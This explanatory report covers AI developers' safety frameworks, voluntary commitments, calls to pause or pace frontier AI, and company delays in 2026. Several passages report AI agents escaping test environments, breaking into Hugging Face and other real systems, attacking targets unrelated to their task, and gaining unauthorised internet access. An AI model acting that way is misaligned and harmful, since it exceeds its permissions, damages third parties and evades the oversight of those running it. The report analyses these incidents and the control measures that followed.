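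OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It seems to have missed that target, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, include no new version. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal deployment and release.

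Safety frameworks now have some legal force. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how it meets such laws, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

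The wording caused a dispute within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High risk for hacking. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at that level. OpenAI answered that it had intended the requirement only for models that can also act alone for long periods. The framework mentions such models in describing the danger, but the requirement does not include that condition.

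### Promises to governments, and how to score them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, guarding the weights of unreleased models, and reporting publicly on what new models could and could not do. None of the commitments required a company to stop development, and no regulator enforced them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

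*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

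The low scores for security may partly reflect secrecy. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, and companies have sensible reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves. High scores also need careful interpretation, because public documents are much better at showing that a company tested a model than whether it tested for long enough. OpenAI came first in the same year that some of its testers complained of having less than a week for testing.

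At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four others, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define levels of risk that they considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those levels. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six to publish it.

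In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria were based on practice in other dangerous industries and included whether a company says how much risk it will accept. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still get only 52%. Most of the frameworks did not specify the capabilities at which a company would pause development, although the companies had promised something close to this in Seoul.

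SaferAI scores documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework and then ignoring it. Some criteria may also be too demanding for now. Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on risk because they have decades of accident records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a model card. Google said it was meeting its commitments. It had called the early version experimental, but if that label is enough to justify a delay, a developer can release a model to the public whenever it likes and report on it later.

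The AI Safety Index is a broader comparison published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Eight outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

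The index covers more than either study but depends more on opinion. The institute chose the indicators and the experts, and a reader who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would give existential safety much less weight. The grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it kept its promises, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing would get the same low grade as one that broke every promise. This edition was published before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

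All three scores rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so the most open companies would tend to score best on all three, even if some secretive company were more careful in practice.

### Does a conditional promise restrain anyone?

Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because if a careful developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. One executive told TIME, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this argument, because in it a leader that takes too much care loses to a team that takes less.

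Anthropic admitted in the new policy that this situation had "not yet arisen". It had also already allowed for it in a footnote to the October 2024 version, which said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a more reckless rival, whereas now it has to pause only if it can show that it is clearly ahead or that all its relevant competitors are careful. The fear of falling behind justifies having an exception, but it is a weaker argument for making it the default not to pause.

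Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they stalled meaningful regulation for years and could have avoided the problem by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which publicly supported SB 53. But companies that say they cannot stop alone ought to be working hard for a rule that would make everyone stop.

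Anthropic's promise to use a significant lead for safety has some value, since even a developer with no rivals would test less than the public wanted. But the promise applies only while Anthropic is well ahead and has least to lose by waiting, so it lapses when competition is most likely to make a developer hurry. Anthropic also decides whether it still has a lead, and its staff will find it easier to believe that a rival is catching up when they want to launch.

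The promise to match careful rivals is better suited to a stag hunt, where each company is willing to be careful if it expects the others to be. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and it has an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all four is only 41%. Even 80% may be optimistic, because rivals' unpublished tests are hard to see.

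OpenAI's clause differs in that it lets the company relax its safeguards only after a rival has done so. If every developer had the same clause and followed it honestly, none could go first. But one developer without such a promise could start a chain of reductions. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with a reckless developer at 30 and two others at 80, one of the two could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the reckless developer, and the other could then drop to 32. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this, but each company could argue that its own reduction added little because another developer had already created most of the danger.

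The record is too short to settle whether conditional promises work. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. It was far from having a secure lead at the time, so its written promise is very unlikely to have required the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no condition about rivals, but stopping would depend entirely on what Anthropic believes.

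The Astra case is better evidence that a written promise can restrain a developer. OpenAI defined a Critical level for hacking in its first framework, in December 2023. More than two and a half years later, it suspected that a model had reached that level, and it held back work it wanted to do. It did not publicly invoke its clause about rivals that lack comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have struggled to apply that clause to Anthropic, which had restricted access to Mythos Preview. The clause will face a harder test if a careless developer releases a model as capable as Astra before OpenAI does.

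## Who has called for a pause or a slowdown, and what came of it?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions into their safety policies because they did not want to be the only careful company in a race. A pause that bound everyone would remove that worry, and people have been asking for one since March 2023. Most of them worked outside the leading companies at first, but by September 2026 they included the people who run those companies.

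### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Everyone could keep using GPT-4, and most other AI research could continue.

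The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute counts 31,810 signatures and says someone maliciously added false ones in the first days. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

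No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, but he also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December and described as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

The institute had conceded in its FAQs that the new regulators and audits it wanted would take longer than six months to set up, but it hoped the letter would at least create the political will for them. Governments started to act that year. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the letter, because ChatGPT had already got politicians' attention.

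### Extinction, then superintelligence

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This time Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed, alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Signing committed them to very little, since the statement included no call to stop anything and no date. That November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the British AI summit that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but they put no limit on training.

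The Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did people from far outside the field, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures, none from the chief executive of a leading developer.

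No government has adopted the ban. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The ban's conditions would be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide how many scientists make a consensus and how to measure public support.

### The builders ask for a brake

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies had to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies, and warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, according to Semafor. He was not asking for a slowdown at the time.

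On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It did not ask anyone to pause yet. The position, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, is that the world should be able to slow down temporarily if AI begins to speed up its own development significantly.

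Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, made more immediate proposals. He wanted outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thought harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that it was too early to propose them.

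On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,386 signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said this was needed because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

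The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever of SSI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that SpaceX's AI company was conspicuously absent.

He also quotes a rough count from the first evening, which compares signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. By this count, the statement had far more support among leaders than among staff in general, though many employees may not have heard of it by then.

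The signatories disagreed about what they wanted, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned version to a panicked one. John Schulman, then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

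### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

He gave two reasons for going further than he had in June. AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not explain in detail how he arrived at this forecast.

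His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need an exemption from competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree on how fast to improve their products.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

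Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but he did not specify when to slow down or by how much. Companies would use the time to align models with human values, understand what happens inside them, test them for longer and operate more carefully. He thought the size of the American lead over China limited how much democracies could slow down by themselves.

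Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI, too, would admit embedded evaluators. Hassabis later said the essay's direction was right but the details still had to be worked out, and none of the three endorsed the whole plan.

Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do almost nothing about Amodei's first concern, because a company could still use the withheld models to build their successors.

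President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days and rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to keep China down. The most progress was on embedding evaluators in AI companies, which did not need government action. Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September included similar measures for the other companies.

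### From stopping to pacing

| Call | Who supported it | What would stop or slow | For how long, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, March 2023 | Academics, Musk and Wozniak, with 31,810 signatures | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Academics and the heads of three developers | Nothing | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Academics and public figures, with 134,015 signatures | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
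| Anthropic's call, June 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing yet | If AI greatly speeds up its own development |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 employees, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing yet | Not specified |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Amodei, with brief support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | The rate at which models improve | Long enough for safety work to keep up |

The builders joined the calls once doing so no longer meant agreeing to an immediate halt. Mowshowitz explains that people could sign the employees' statement even if they thought it was too early to slow down, because they only had to agree that the tools should exist. Events also helped bring the builders in. AI hacking was a forecast in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to explain how its own agents had broken into another company.

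The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that some people on the left had thought talk of AI risk was marketing, and that Sanders did much to persuade them otherwise. Rodriguez reports that about two-thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast.

OpenAI had already raised the idea of pacing in February 2023, when it suggested that the most advanced projects might one day agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The 2023 letter quoted this suggestion and replied that the time had come.

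Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He is probably right about much of the technical research. But the letter also called for regulators, auditors and liability rules, which take governments years to create. Amodei himself complained in June 2026 that government action was at least a year behind the technology. He argues, however, that laws written in 2023 could easily have missed the real dangers, and that asking developers for transparency was the better first step.

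The new demand, that companies pace themselves, has wide support partly because it is vague. An outsider with access to a company's computing records could have checked whether it had obeyed the 2023 letter. Checking whether a company is pacing itself is much harder, because any company that runs some safety tests can claim to be doing so. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who prefers pacing to a pause, admits in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

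### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The 2023 letter first cites the paper on large language models that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru and three of her co-authors objected to the letter within days. They argued that it drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's writing and art, and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They wanted rules that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

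The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about these harms too, had supported laws against them, and saw no need to choose. People seem able to worry about both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, may still have to choose which to prioritize.

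Gebru and her colleagues had a stronger argument about the proposed remedy. A six-month pause in training larger models would have left every existing system in use, so it would have done very little for workers or artists those systems had already harmed.

### Would computing power pile up?

Suppose the computing power used for the largest training run grows fourfold every year. If developers stop training for two years but keep buying chips, the first run after the pause can use sixteen times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the pause, people would have had several models of intermediate size to study and get used to. AI researchers call the unused capacity that builds up an overhang. OpenAI raised this concern in the same February 2023 statement that the letter quoted, arguing that building AGI sooner might make progress more gradual because fewer chips would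 have accumulated.

In the example, the developers have after two years only caught up with where they would have been without a pause, so it does not show that a pause makes dangerous models arrive sooner. The world gains two more years to prepare but loses experience with the models in between. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much researchers could have learned from the older models during the pause.

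The overhang would also be smaller if investors stopped paying for chips that nobody could use for training. Governments could shrink it further by ending the pause in stages, for instance by letting the largest training run at most double in size each year. Pacing limits growth this way from the beginning, which is one reason to prefer it to a sudden stop.

Research advances can also accumulate during a pause. If a rule limited only large training runs, developers could use their chips to run existing models as researchers, and those models might find more efficient ways to train the next one. If a pause allowed this work, capabilities could jump further when it ended than they would from the accumulated chips alone. This concern was minor in 2023 but is serious now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

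The overhang argument could be correct, but Altman's conduct gives some reason to doubt how much weight OpenAI put on it. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand global chip production, which would make any later overhang much larger.

### What would people lose by waiting?

People who die while a treatment is delayed are as much victims of a decision as people who die in an accident. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The hosts of *ModelTalk* discussed how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures.

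Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would lower the risk of human extinction. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 5 million more deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,600. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about one in 130. Someone who fears extinction as much as Amodei seems to would accept a delay in either case, but someone who thinks the danger is close to zero, or that waiting would not reduce it, would not.

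These figures probably overstate the harm of waiting. Rodriguez points out that existing models would still be available if developers stopped building more powerful ones, and that scientists have hardly begun to use them. Amodei also estimates that drugs take seven or eight years to get through regulators, and he expects AI to overload the system with new candidates. If so, some discoveries would have to wait for approval even without a pause.

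Venkatesh Rao argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that slower progress is smoother, and therefore faster in the end. That could be true if a serious accident would otherwise lead governments to shut the technology down for years. But nobody knows how likely such an accident is, and a company that would not have caused one would have slowed down without any benefit.

### Do the leaders want rules only they can afford?

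In a post quoted by Berkowitz, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump official, responded to the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the essay had been "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because the companies affected by a rule care much more about it than anyone else does.

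The economic part of the charge is plausible. Suppose audits and embedded evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year. At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in sales would spend half of its revenue. A limit on the speed of progress could help the leaders even more by making it harder for anyone to overtake them.

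Amodei's June proposal would exempt models below a certain amount of computing power, so most start-ups would pay nothing. The exemption would help a company trying to join the leaders less, because it would face the full cost before it had their income. A government could pay for the evaluations itself or charge developers in proportion to their revenue.

Critics also ask who the evaluators would be. The conservative site Hot Air claims in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the likely evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic's founders and investors. The article exaggerates in describing the whole field of AI safety as Amodei's creation, since others worked on it long before Anthropic existed. But an evaluator should not depend on the company it inspects, and a law could require disclosure of such ties or let a regulator assign the evaluators.

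A rule can make the leading companies richer and still prevent a disaster, so showing that Anthropic would benefit does not show that the rule is bad. Refusing Sacks's dare would not have proved that OpenAI and Anthropic were lying either, because in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still refuse to do so alone. Both companies did voluntarily hold back some work that year.

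In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, fears that under Amodei's plan the state will leave the companies to police themselves, whereas Sacks fears that it will protect them too much. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In a newsletter about the same article, Karpf answers that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish the banks. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a problem but can't fine the company or stop a launch. Amodei partly agrees, since he asks governments to make the evaluators compulsory.

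### Calling for restraint while building

Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in the same month that he registered xAI, which announced its first model, Grok, that November. He used the months in which he had asked others to pause to build a competitor. This did not break the letter's terms, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and Grok was weaker in xAI's own tests.

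Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 and called for a coordinated way to pause four months later. It released a public version of its Mythos model around the same time. After Amodei's September essay, the company went ahead with its share sale and released Claude Fable 5.2. Karpf says Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that SpaceX's AI business had raised $20 billion to build faster.

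Some of their conduct, however, suggests that they are sincere. In an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale doesn't slow down any model, so Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks is better evidence, because that delay affected capability work. Anthropic also promised substantial money to support its June proposal, which would let the government block Anthropic's own releases. If the company's lobbyists later privately tried to weaken that power, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's sincerity.

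Most of these executives asked for a limit on everyone, so continuing to build in the meantime is consistent with their calls for restraint. But it can still speed up the field. In his second essay, Amodei says a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this means Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He does not think the leading companies' safety practices are nearly good enough to make up for the second race.

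## When developers held back in 2026, did their rivals follow?

The companies that called for a slowdown while they kept building also delayed some of their own work in 2026. Amodei expects careful practices to spread. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it feared that a careful developer that stopped alone would only fall behind. The 2026 delays give some evidence of whether rivals are more likely to copy a developer that holds back or to pull ahead of it.

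Most of them came after a summer when it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped their test environments and, in some cases, broken into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### Limited release after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April because of its hacking ability, and a public version followed in June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

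Anthropic's extra delay was closer to two months, counting from the April announcement rather than from February. It spent the six weeks before the announcement testing the model, which it would have had to do with any new model before selling it. Two months is still a long delay in a market where leads last only a few months.

No rival seems to have slowed development in response. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra four months later, Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability. Rivals did limit their releases, with OpenAI restricting access to Astra's hacking abilities in September and Google restricting access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. They may have copied Anthropic, or faced the same problem once their own models were equally capable.

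A developer also gives up much less by limiting a release than by stopping, since it can still earn money from selected customers and use the model for its own research. Companies often release a product to a few customers first because they are short of computing power or want to find faults. Argon's restricted launch is therefore weak evidence that Google gave up anything for safety.

### August at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

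Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure form of code execution, then decided separately for each research workload whether it could resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems.

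Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week pause covered only some training, and that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold.

OpenAI has not given a dollar figure for the "great cost and delays" it reported. One of the few figures available comes from Greg Brockman, who said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Those projects may not have taken up a quarter of its engineers' time, and the engineers moved to security work that OpenAI badly needed.

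OpenAI did not expect its pause to hold anyone else back. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", Axios reports.

Anthropic also stopped some work that month. It halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with and would have had good reason to stop anyway, so it may not have been following OpenAI's example. Halting outside tests also temporarily reduced harm assessment, though it may have been the only safe option until the test environments were secure.

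Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay on 15 September while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a common rule, but Meta might have waited longer if its rivals had also had to wait.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause was shorter than August's but covered more. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. It resumed on 1 October, after fixing the flaws the agents found and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier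 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI describes restarting only training and internal use, so customers probably kept access throughout.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the repairs. In a separate review, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

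Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause. OpenAI only made the pause public around 25 September, and Anthropic must have prepared its launch well before that, so the release doesn't show Anthropic taking advantage of OpenAI's restraint. Eleven days is also too short for a rival to redirect much research in response.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a launch planned for October. But it gave up less than a company with nothing new to sell would have, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and OpenAI released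 GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Earlier that month, Altman had written that pacing did not mean stopping, and that it would sacrifice some speed but be "well worth this cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also said developers didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

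### Six weeks before the next Claude

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Press reports often confused this delay with two other measures in the essay. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its controls. CyberScoop, for example, applied the six weeks to public release and staff use instead of the start of pretraining.

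It is unclear which models the release pause affected. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to update Mythos and Fable in recent months. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out three weeks before the essay.

Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That number suggests a lot of work, but its significance is hard to judge without knowing how serious the problems were.

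The delay also predated the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's October prospectus had disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic is legally responsible for what the prospectus says, so it probably did change its plans.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month gap between two American developers, and about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China.

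A six-week delay to pretraining can set a developer back by less than the six weeks these comparisons assume, because its researchers can spend that time improving their methods. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up research, but the difference between days and weeks shows that the effect of a pause depends heavily on which work continues.

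Ortutay reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 77% more progress in a year than it did at its old speed.

Investors did not visibly punish the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, and they closed 15.9% higher. But Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding Anthropic at the end of that day, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Unconfirmed rumours also circulated that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it does suggest they didn't expect it to cost much.

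### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period for models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after training one, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The rule applies to the stage when outsiders are least likely to notice haste. Two weeks would also give staff a better chance of finding the kind of faults the 24-hour checks on Mythos Preview missed.

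The wait should slow research only slightly at first. By the earlier formula for lost research time, a 14-day wait sets the successor back by about two days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by a week if it doubles the speed. The loss recurs with each new model and can add up. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. On these figures, the 14-day rule would slow dangerous capabilities more than the six-week delay, which got most of the headlines.

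Anthropic has presented its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and it decides which research counts as safety work. The same project can serve both safety and capability, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at research. Tech Trenches complains that the essay does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of what the new model did in that time. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do this if the company gave them its computing records.

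### Google's November releases

The table summarises the best-documented cases.

| Delay | What prompted it | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | Cost claimed | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Hacking ability in tests | General release, for about two months | Internal and partner use | Part of a lead of several months | Later adopted limited releases |
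| OpenAI, August | An incident and Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | "Great cost and delays" | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents |
| Anthropic, August | Its own incidents | Outside hacking tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Lower-risk training | Not known | OpenAI was already holding back work |
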